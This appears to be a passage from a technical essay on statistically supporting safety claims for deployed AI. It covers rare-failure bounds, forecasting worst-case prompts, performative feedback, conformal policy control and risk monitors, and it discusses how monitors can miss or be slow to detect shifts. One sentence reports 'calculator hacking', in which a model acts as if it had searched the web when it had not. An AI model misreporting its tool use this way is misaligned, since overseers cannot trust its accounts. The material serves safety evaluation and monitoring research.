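Before release, a developer may have no failures to count. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when a report on more than 30 patients shows no complications from an operation.

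The limit for 10,000 clean trials is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations. The trials also can't separate the two rates in the example above. A system that fails once in 10,000 interactions has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 trials, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 90% chance. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean trials, all drawn from the population the system will serve.

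The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a model with 1,000 clean trials has a limit ten times as high as a model with 10,000, even if the first model is safer. The paper recommends combining the data with what is already known about the risk. That is good advice for decisions, but a safety claim that depends on prior knowledge is only as convincing as that knowledge, and little may be known about a new model.

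Developers can also learn more from each trial. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

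To estimate such small probabilities from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. If the original model gave 500 answers and none were harmful, the rule of three would only put an upper limit of 6 in 1,000 on the probability.

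The method requires access to the model's weights and an accurate judge of harm. Each estimate applies to only one wording of a request. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 after an ordinary rewording.

### Forecasting failures that testing misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test. Their method has four steps:

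1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be measurable even if no sampled answer has shown the behaviour, because developers can compute the probability of a specific harmful text directly.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
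4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n should exceed, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of a million. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have found no failure.

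Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is impressive for behaviour that may never have appeared in the test, but if a forecast is ten times too low, a claimed risk of 1% is really 10%.

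The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the linear trend continues beyond the data. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model.

Forecasts did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. With only 44 test prompts per forecast, the forecasts were too low for all eleven open models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecasts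 were too high for four of five measures, including one for offensive openings. Because the forecasts can be too low or too high, a developer can't rely on them to be cautious.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a shift can make the forecast badly wrong while barely changing the distribution. Suppose a new and much riskier kind of prompt never appears in the test but makes up 2 in every N deployment prompts, so a deployment of N prompts would contain only about two of them. For large N, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is close to zero, yet the score exceeded by one prompt in N can be higher in deployment than in the test distribution by any amount. That divergence also determines the detection delay, so the shift is very hard to detect from the scores.

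OpenAI has checked a different type of forecast against deployed use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders measured the rate of misbehaviour in these replies, which served as the forecast. After release, the same graders measured the rate in real traffic. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

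For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging evidence that past traffic can represent future traffic for fairly common failures, at least from one version of a chatbot to the next. The evidence doesn't extend to the rarest failures because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic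 failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

### Heavy use shortens the wait

A popular model can receive this many messages within seconds. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the UNU article on its use. At that volume, an operator who wanted only one false alarm a year would need γ to be about 900 billion. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, Lorden's formula still gives a delay of only about 196,000 observations for the tenfold rise in failures. ChatGPT would receive that many messages in about seven seconds and fail on about 20 of them.

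This is a strong reply if every message gets a correct label immediately. Human reviewers can't label messages that fast. A team that grades 1,000 random messages a day would need about 24 days to detect the change with the two-failure rule. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the service would produce about six million failures in that time. Slow labelling does more harm when a service is heavily used, because more failures happen each day.

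Automatic graders are fast enough, but they make mistakes. Suppose a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers. Each interaction then provides about a thirty-sixth as much evidence as with a perfect grader, and the delay grows to about 7 million messages, including about 700 failures. ChatGPT would still handle that many messages in about four minutes. The bigger difficulty is that the grader's error rate has to stay constant. If the share of good answers wrongly flagged rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, perhaps because users took up a new kind of creative writing, flags would increase slightly more than if real failures had become ten times as common.

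Many systems also have far less traffic. A specialised tool with 1,000 uses a day would take more than three weeks to reach 24,400 observations, even if someone checked every answer. A general-purpose model has the same problem with its rarer uses if the operator wants a separate alarm for each.

### Recoverable and irreversible failures

Whether 20 or 700 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines stakes as low when a few decisions cannot do much harm, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

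Christiano makes this precise with two quantities, ρ and k. Here ρ is the most loss a single decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the latest data. The damage before retraining takes effect is at most about ρk. If this is small compared with everything at stake, a shift is tolerable, because the system does badly for a while and then adapts. Christiano argues that the total loss over T decisions should grow only in proportion to ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. The proof covers a simple class of learning problems, and he extends it to neural networks by informal argument.

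A shift alarm works well in this setting. Suppose a customer-service agent starts granting $50 refunds it should refuse. If the alarm sounds after 20 mistakes and the company then stops the agent, the company has lost $1,000. It can work out in advance how much labelling is worth paying for.

Low stakes alone do not make a system safe. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that humans don't understand. An alarm that relies on human labels would not help, because the reviewers would mark the harmful decisions as acceptable.

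In high-stakes situations, one decision can cause an irreversible loss. An agent might delete the only copy of a hospital's records, or a chatbot might give someone the missing step for making a biological weapon. An alarm that counts such failures cannot sound until the first has happened, whatever its threshold. If each interaction has a 1 in 10 million chance of failure and there are a million interactions a day, the chance of at least one failure within ten days is 63%.

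Testing alone cannot rule out such a failure either. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in the next N interactions is at most 5%. The failure rate must then be no more than about 0.05/N, and by the rule of three, showing this takes about 60N trials without a failure. A guarantee for one year of use would therefore require about 60 years' worth of failure-free testing at the same volume, with no shift in all that time.

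An alarm could instead respond to warning signs before a failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a measure of how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour. This could give warning before the first failure if prompts become more dangerous gradually. However, it would give no warning if the first prompt of a new kind caused the catastrophe, as in Schwarzer and Niekum's construction.

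Operators can also make some failures reversible. If a bank holds an agent's transfers for a day before releasing the money, someone can cancel a wrong transfer if an alarm sounds within that day. Dangerous instructions, however, cannot be taken back once a user has read them.

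## When the system's own actions change the data

An alarm is meant for unexpected changes, but some changes are expected because the developer or the system itself causes them. For example, a company that lets its customer-service agent grant refunds more freely knows when the change will start and at least part of what it will look like. The company may be able to work out the new risk in advance instead of waiting for a monitor to count failures.

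A shift caused by the system's own outputs, actions or updates is an endogenous shift. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use the term for vehicles that start to plan more cautiously and thereby change how the traffic around them moves. Endogenous shifts have three sources:

- **The system's choice of actions.** An agent that grants more refunds without a receipt will see more of the outcomes of such refunds, even if the customers behave exactly as before.
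- **The response of people and other agents.** Fraudsters hear that the company no longer asks for receipts, and more of them apply.
- **Retraining on the results.** The company trains the next version of the agent on the new cases and deploys it, which changes the agent's choices and everyone's responses again.

The developer decides when to retrain the system and knows how it chooses its actions, but has no description of how other people will respond.

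### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard framework for this problem, in which deploying a predictor f produces a data distribution D(f). Let J(f, g) be the expected loss of predictor g on data drawn from D(f), which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the decoupled performative risk. A developer who tests a new predictor g on data collected under the old predictor f measures J(f, g), but users face J(g, g) after the release. The two can differ even if the developer has unlimited test data.

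Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest pushes some borrowers into default. If the bank predicts a default rate of θ, the true rate is 2% + 0.5θ. A bank that starts by predicting 2% will observe 3%. If it retrains and predicts 3%, it will observe 3.5%. Predicting 3.5% then leads to 3.75%, and with more retraining the rate approaches 4%. A prediction of 4% produces a default rate of 4%, so further retraining changes nothing. The 4% prediction is a stable point, meaning a predictor that has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces.

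A stable point need not have low risk. If the bank had predicted 0%, only 2% of borrowers would have defaulted, and the average squared error of its predictions would have been 0.020, compared with about 0.038 at the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues note that stability and the lowest risk after deployment do not imply one another, although they prove that the two are close when the loss function is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data respond weakly enough. A system can therefore settle at a risk well above the tolerated level, and a monitor that looks only for change would not detect the problem.

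Repeated retraining does not always converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the usual conditions for convergence: the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and a change in the model shifts the data by less than a limit set by the shape of the loss. In the bank example with squared error, a one-point rise in the prediction must raise the true default rate by less than one point. If the true rate were 2% + θ, each round of retraining would add two points until all the borrowers defaulted.

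These conditions do not cover neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining can quickly become unstable if that response is discontinuous, so that a tiny change in the model causes an abrupt change in the data.

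### Reweighting for the system's own choices

A change in the system's choices is the easiest kind to handle in advance. Suppose the refund agent can either ask for a receipt first (action A) or pay at once (action B). The current, safe policy randomly picks A for 90% of requests and B for 10%. A failure is a payment to a fraudster, which happens in 1% of cases with A and 10% with B, so the current risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Customers like B, so the company considers using A and B equally often.

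Let p(x) be the probability of situation x, and ℓ(x, a) the expected loss from taking action a in it. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in that situation, and π(a|x) the probability under the new one. The risk of the new policy is

Σ p(x) · π(a|x) · ℓ(x, a) = Σ p(x) · π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] · ℓ(x, a),

where the sums run over all situations and actions. The right-hand side multiplies and divides by π₀(a|x), which changes nothing. But it is now an average over data from the old policy, with each loss multiplied by the likelihood ratio π/π₀. The company can therefore estimate the new policy's risk before using it.

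In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. Under the old policy, A contributes 0.9 percentage points to the failure rate and B contributes 1. Multiplying each contribution by its ratio gives 0.5 + 5 = 5.5%, the correct risk for an even split.

The developer has both policies and can compute this ratio directly, whereas the weights for prompts have to be estimated. For a language model, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method works only if the old policy gives a nonzero probability to every action that the new one might take, because otherwise the ratio is infinite. It also requires p(x) and ℓ(x, a) to be the same under both policies, which means that nobody changes their behavior in response to the new policy.

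### Agents that choose their next data point

Data from an agent that learns as it works are harder to reweight, because each choice depends on everything the agent has seen so far. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues call this multistep feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024). The agent starts with independent cases from one distribution. At every later step, it picks the next input from a distribution that can depend on all earlier inputs and results. The relation between inputs and results, P(Y|X), stays the same throughout.

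In protein design, for example, a program proposes a protein, a laboratory measures it, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. The chemistry stays the same, but the program's choices drift towards unusual proteins that it predicts will perform well, and its predictions may be least reliable for those proteins.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives every case the same weight because every ordering of the data is equally likely. The 2024 paper replaces this with a general formula:

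weight of case i = (total probability of the orderings in which i comes last) / (total probability of all orderings).

Prinster and colleagues prove that with these weights the usual coverage guarantee holds for any joint distribution that has a density, exchangeable or not. This seems to remove conformal prediction's central assumption, exchangeability, but the method requires knowing the joint distribution, which ordinary conformal methods don't. The number of orderings is also enormous, about 10¹⁶⁸ for 105 cases.

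Both problems are smaller under feedback covariate shift. The unknown P(Y|X) contributes the same factor to every ordering, so it cancels out and leaves only the probabilities of the agent's own choices, which the agent can compute. With 100 starting cases and five further steps, the exact calculation still takes about 12 billion terms, while an approximation that uses only the last two steps takes about 11,000.

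In simulated protein design with 32 starting measurements, this two-step approximation kept coverage at or above the target through all five design steps, while standard conformal prediction and an earlier one-step correction fell below it. A three-step version maintained its target coverage for 70 steps of active learning, in which a program chooses the data points it is most uncertain about. When the predictor was a neural network, some prediction intervals were infinitely wide because the agent had moved too far from its earlier data for that data to support a useful interval. Limiting how far the agent's choices could move made the intervals finite again without losing coverage.

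### Capping the likelihood ratio

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues turn that limit into the quantity to calibrate. A developer might instead estimate the risk of many candidate policies from old data and deploy the boldest one that looks safe. That would be a mistake, because it favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a cap β. For each action, take the smaller of π(a|x) and β · π₀(a|x), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy.
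2. Reweight the old data to estimate the capped policy's risk. As a precaution, count the case not yet seen as a failure with the largest possible weight.
3. Start with the smallest β and raise it for as long as this estimate stays at or below the tolerated risk, α. Deploy the last policy that passed.

For the refund agent, a limit of 2 on the final ratio lets B's share at most double, from 10% to 20%. The risk is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. To get this split of 80% and 20%, the paper's β must be 1.25 rather than 2, because the rescaling in the first step raises the shares again. Setting β = 2 would leave 50% for A and 20% for B, which rescale to about 71% and 29%, with a risk of 3.6%. The agent can produce the 80% and 20% split by drawing an action from the new policy, always accepting A, accepting B one time in four, and drawing again after each rejection.

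Suppose the company tolerates a risk of 3% and has 1,000 past cases, with 9 failures among 900 uses of A and 10 among 100 uses of B. If a policy uses B in 20% of cases, each past case of A has a weight of 0.89 and each past case of B a weight of 2. The weighted failures add up to 28, and the unseen case adds 2. Dividing 30 by the total weight of 1,002 gives 2.99%, so the policy just passes.

For losses between 0 and 1 and α below one half, the theorem guarantees that the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α)ε, where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. The ε term matters a great deal when the tolerance is strict. If α is 1% and ε is 0.01, the bound is 1.99%, almost twice α. The guarantee also requires the safe policy's true risk to be at most α. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because the exact ones take too long to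 compute, so the theorem does not strictly cover the version they ran.

They tested policy control in two main settings. The first was active learning on three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, with an artificial rule that made some data points off limits. The method kept violations at the chosen level of 20% while the model's predictions improved. In the second, a small language model with 14 million parameters searched for better sequences in simulated molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the simulation's rules, whereas policy control kept the rate close to the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% also led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

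These results show that the method can steer a learning system, but tolerances of 20% and 60% are far above the 1% or less that a safety claim would need. The simulations also could not react to the model.

### When other people respond

The refund calculation assumed that B fails 10% of the time however often the agent uses it. Suppose fraudsters notice that the agent now uses B half the time, and B's failure rate rises to 20%. The true risk is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. The reweighted estimate is still 5.5%, because it is computed from old data and a ratio that contains only the agent's own probabilities. More data from the old policy would make the company more confident in the incorrect 5.5% estimate.

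The cap helps if the response is gradual. The table assumes that B's failure rate rises linearly with its share, from 10% at a 10% share to 20% at a 50% share.

| Policy | Share of B | Reweighted estimate | B's failure rate after the response | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 1.9% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Capped | 20% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Even split | 50% | 5.5% | 20% | 10.5% |

The capped policy misses the 3% tolerance by much less than the even split does. If the company knew how steep the line was, it could allow for the response. The highest share of B that keeps the risk within 3% is 22% if nobody responds and 18% with this response. Several methods similarly assume an upper limit on how strongly the world reacts and add a margin based on that limit.

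### Small steps from a safe start

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, apply the idea to a system with one adjustable threshold, λ, where higher values are safer. The operator starts at a threshold so strict that it causes no loss and collects data there. For each lower threshold, the operator then computes

estimated loss on the current data + allowance for sampling error + τ · (current threshold − new threshold).

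The last term is the margin for people's response. The operator moves to the lowest threshold at which the sum is at most α, collects new data, and repeats until the steps are too small to be worth taking.

The method assumes that moving the threshold changes the distribution of losses by at most γ times the size of the move, and that τ is at least γ. If both assumptions hold, then with a probability the user chooses, the risk stays within α at every threshold along the way. Unlike an alarm, the method therefore lets the operator reach the final setting without passing through an unsafe period.

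Li and colleagues tested this on credit records, in a simulation where applicants could improve their scores by 0.3 if that got them automatic approval. They set the tolerated risk at 30% and used 2,000 cases per step. The thresholds stayed safe whenever τ was large enough, and also for some values of τ below γ. They could check that γ was at most 1.38 because they had programmed the applicants' response. They acknowledge that γ is typically unknown in real use, and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ.

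A lower tolerance requires a smaller first step. With τ = 1.38 and a 30% tolerance, the first step can cover at most 22% of the scale from 0 to 1, even if the estimated loss is zero. With a 1% tolerance, it can cover at most 0.7%.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for robots that move among people. A vehicle predicts the paths of those around it and keeps clear of a zone around each predicted path. If it narrows the zone, it drives differently, the others move differently, and the old data no longer show how wide the zone should be. The method makes the next zone wide enough to cover the deviations from the predicted paths seen so far, plus a margin of κ times the planned reduction. The factor κ combines how strongly the others react to the vehicle's plan with how strongly the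 plan reacts to the width of the zone.

In a simulation with five other drones, the first zone had a radius of 8 metres, and in 200 flights the others mostly stayed within 1.31 metres of their predicted paths. With κ = 0.6, the next radius r has to satisfy r = 1.31 + 0.6 · (8 − r), which gives 3.82 metres. After a few more rounds, the radius settled at about 1 metre.

The guarantee requires a safe starting radius and a known limit on the reactions. Given both, each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, except for a small chance that the latest data were misleading. The experiments set this chance at 5% per round, so after 20 rounds the theory no longer rules out a misleading sample in at least one round. The proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third, so it does not explain why the drones' radius settled.

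In the drone simulation, all the methods avoided every collision, including those that ignored how the other drones would react, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely reacted. A simulation of a car and a pedestrian was a harder test. When the car adjusted its zone to the latest data without a margin, the share of pedestrian paths inside the zone fell to almost zero in the early rounds. With the margin, the share stayed at the 90% target throughout.

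### A guarantee for the point where retraining settles

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, seek a weaker guarantee. Their prediction sets should have the promised coverage once retraining has reached a stable point, but coverage may fail before then. They assume that if two predictors are a distance d apart, the probability of any event differs by at most L · d between the data distributions they produce. If the system ends up within a distance e of the stable point, and the developer calibrates on fresh data collected after fixing the predictor, coverage at the stable point is at least 1 − α − L · e.

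In the bank example, the default rate settles only if L is below 1. The stable rate is 2% / (1 − L), which is 4% when L is 0.5 and 20% when L is 0.9. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the 2% becomes an error of 0.2 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. Feedback therefore magnifies errors by 1/(1 − L). Halving a statistical error takes four times the data, so to offset this the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

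For L of 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment without sometimes returning a set that contains all possible answers. The proof uses two environments. In one, the true rate is always slightly above whatever the system predicts, and in the other it is slightly below. At any given moment the two are too similar to distinguish from a limited sample. But retraining drives the first towards 100% and the second towards 0%, where the correct answers are opposite. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular system with strong feedback may still behave well. Mahrous and Di Pietro also cite a proof by Juan Perdomo that a system can always meet a weaker goal, matching its predicted probabilities to the observed frequencies across many subgroups, however strong the feedback.

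The paper's main practical test again used credit records with simulated applicants. Standard conformal prediction was calibrated on data from before the applicants reacted, and its coverage fell well below the 90% target as manipulation grew. The paper's method kept coverage close to the target by giving wider intervals.

Binny and Dixit also aim for a stable point, with vehicles that repeatedly recalibrate and replan. With two vehicles, calibrating only once made the predictions far too cautious. The other vehicle left its predicted zone 0.3% of the time, when 15% was acceptable. With three vehicles, calibrating once made the predictions far too confident, and the rate was 40% against a target of 10%. Ignoring an endogenous shift can therefore cause errors in either direction. Four rounds of recalibration lowered the rate for three vehicles to 11%, or to 7% when the researchers also retrained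 the predictor. But when they ran the version without retraining for longer, its zones began to change again, so the point it had reached was unstable.

### Could anyone know the bounds for a general-purpose agent?

These methods let a developer account for a shift in advance if the developer can compute how the system's choices will change and has a trustworthy limit on how much everyone else will respond. A bank with a single credit threshold can come close to meeting both conditions. It could try slightly different thresholds in different branches and measure how applicants react. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend roughly this approach, estimating L from pilot deployments.

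Even the first part is difficult for a general-purpose agent. A new version may use tools that the old one never had, so the old data would contain no such cases to reweight. Long tasks are also difficult because the likelihood ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios for its steps. If the new version is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, the ratio for the trajectory is about 9,000. A few past cases would then dominate the estimate, and a cap low enough to prevent this would keep the agent close to its old behaviour.

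Limits on the response are even more doubtful. They all require that a small change in the system cause a proportionally small change in the data. The size of a change is obvious for a threshold, but for language models there is no agreed measure under which similar versions are sure to get similar reactions. People's reactions can also change abruptly. A pedestrian either crosses or waits, and once someone publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of others can use it the same day.

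Mahrous and Di Pietro's own model of manipulation supports the same conclusion. In it, people change their features to get a better result, and the strength of the feedback is inversely proportional to the money or effort this takes. Rewording a prompt takes seconds, whereas improving a credit record takes money and months of effort, so a chatbot that people are trying to misuse may well be in the range where L exceeds 1.

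A pilot can't settle the question either, because it only shows how people responded to a limited trial while it lasted. If the refund company tried the even split for one week, the pilot might end before any fraudster noticed.

A developer who can't measure the response may still be able to limit its effects. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise operators with strong feedback to reduce the predictor's influence on decisions, because collecting more data would not help. The refund company could cap payments without a receipt at 100 a day, each for $50. It would then lose at most $5,000 a day through B, whatever the fraudsters did. This works because the company can count the payments and knows what each one costs, which is not true of most of what a chatbot writes.

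Calculating the expected shift also makes a monitor more useful. After the switch to an even split, overall failures should rise from 1.9% to 5.5%, and a monitor that wasn't adjusted for the new policy would raise an alarm over a change the company had planned. For a monitor that tracked only cases of B, the expected failure rate would be 10% both before and after the switch. If that rate then rose to 20%, a gambler who had bet on that figure would typically have 100 times the original stake after about 100 uses of B. By then the agent would have paid about 20 fraudsters, and the monitor could count each fraud only after the company discovered it.

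## Guarantees that do not need a stable distribution

It is hard to justify assuming a limit on how strongly people respond to a general-purpose model. Some guarantees need neither this assumption nor a stable distribution, but they differ from the guarantee that a calibrated threshold provides. Risk monitoring bounds the average risk so far. Adjusting a threshold online controls the error rate over a long run. A third approach bounds the probability that the next action causes harm, provided that a list of theories about the world includes the true one.

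### Intervals that stay valid during monitoring

An operator with graded answers can put a confidence interval around the failure rate. An ordinary 95% interval has the same weakness as a fixed-sample shift test: it is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, not for daily checks. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with the chosen probability. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, "for every t" moves inside the probability statement:

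P(θ_t lies in the interval C_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here θ_t is the unknown quantity after t observations, and δ is the permitted chance that the interval ever fails to contain it. The operator can therefore check the interval at any time and stop whenever it looks bad.

This freedom widens the intervals surprisingly little. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) constructed sequences that are at most twice as wide as ordinary intervals over a very large range of sample sizes. For losses between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 observations and 2.1 points after 10,000. Other formulas give narrower intervals when failures are rare.

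The unknown quantity may also change over time. Each observation has an expected value given what came before it, and Howard and colleagues estimate the average of these expected values over all steps so far. Their method does not require the observations to be independent or to have the same mean.

### Testing the running risk

The running risk is the average risk over the interactions so far, whatever their distributions:

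R̄_t = (E[ℓ₁] + … + E[ℓ_t]) / t,

where ℓᵢ is the loss in interaction i. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether it has risen too far above the risk before deployment. The promise is that if the running risk never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. Their test has three steps:

1. Use labelled calibration data to compute an upper confidence limit on the original risk.
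2. After each labelled case in deployment, use a confidence sequence to compute a lower limit on the running risk.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance, such as five percentage points.

The operator can also replace the upper limit and tolerance with a fixed maximum risk. The proof assumes that the cases are independent and the losses have a known maximum, but each case can come from a different distribution and the labels can arrive late.

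The test raised no alarm for several visible but harmless changes. Of the various distortions applied to images of handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the classifier enough for an alarm, though this arguably looks the least harmful to people. On photographs with three densities of fog, only the densest consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated five points.

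For a safety claim, an upper limit on the running risk is more useful than the absence of an alarm. A monitor may fail to raise an alarm only because it has received too few labels. An upper limit of 1.2% means that the average risk so far is at most 1.2%, and the limit will be high if labels are scarce.

But a long safe history can hide a recent increase in risk. Suppose the tolerated level is 1%, and a system's risk is 0.5% for 10,000 interactions and then jumps to 5%. The running risk reaches 1% only after another 1,250 interactions. If the safe period had lasted 100,000 interactions, the running risk would take another 12,500 to reach 1%, with about 625 failures along the way, and the monitor would take even longer to detect the increase with confidence.

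Looking for a change in the risk avoids some of this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk. The method assumes a single change from one fixed distribution to another, which describes chatbot traffic poorly.

### Betting that the risk is too high now

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) monitors the risk at each step instead of the average. The null hypothesis is that, at every step, the expected loss given the history so far is at most α. The interactions need not be independent, so each prompt may depend on earlier answers.

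The monitor bets against this hypothesis. After each loss z between 0 and 1, it multiplies its money by

1 + λ · (z − α),

where it chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the loss. It raises an alarm when one unit has grown to 1/δ. As with a conformal martingale, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to δ.

Suppose α is 1% and λ is 4. A failure multiplies the money by 4.96 and a success multiplies it by 0.96, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 when the failure rate is 1%. If the rate is 5%, one unit typically grows to 100 in about 110 graded answers, including five or six failures. But at a safe rate of 0.5%, the same bet leaves about 4% of the stake after 100 answers, and the monitor must win back the loss before it can raise an alarm. The betting rule that Timans and colleagues use therefore sets λ to zero while the average observed loss is at or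 below α.

The test used satellite images from 16 years, with a classifier trained on the first 11. As land use changed, the classifier's answer sets left out the correct label more often. The betting monitor detected violations sooner than the other monitors with a false-alarm guarantee. A simple running average of the losses reacted earlier but raised too many false alarms.

The choice between the two null hypotheses matters when risk varies regularly. If a chatbot has a risk of 0.5% on weekdays and 2% at weekends, its weekly average is about 0.93%. This meets a 1% limit on average risk but exceeds a 1% limit on the risk at each step every weekend. An operator has to decide whether the safety claim is about the average or about each step.

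The false-alarm guarantee also applies to each threshold separately. As Timans and colleagues point out, it does not cover an operator who monitors many filter settings and keeps switching to one that still looks safe.

### Adding labels from another model

Human labels are expensive, but an automatic grader can label far more answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines the two by using the human labels to estimate the grader's error. In its simplest form, the estimate is

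grader's failure rate on unlabelled cases + (human rate − grader's rate on labelled cases).

Suppose the grader flags 3% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. People check another 200 answers and find that 2% are failures, while the grader flags 2.5% of them. The estimated failure rate is 3% + (2% − 2.5%) = 2.5%. A bad grader makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the human labels correct any systematic error. Using these estimates in a confidence sequence for the running risk gives the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as before.

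The paper tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running risk crossed its limit at about step 280. A monitor that used only the human labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method raised one at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and an adjustable weight on its labels, the alarm came at about step 450. These are modest reductions in delay, and the usual false-alarm limit in these experiments was 25%, much looser than a safety claim would require.

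The method requires the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step to be random draws from the same distribution. If users choose which answers to report, or reviewers choose the interesting ones, the correction may be wrong.

### Random audits of real use

An operator can meet this requirement by choosing cases at random. The earlier nurse example used a random sample taken after the quarter ended. An operator who wants a running figure can instead make a random choice after each interaction, for example by sending it to a human grader with a probability of 1%.

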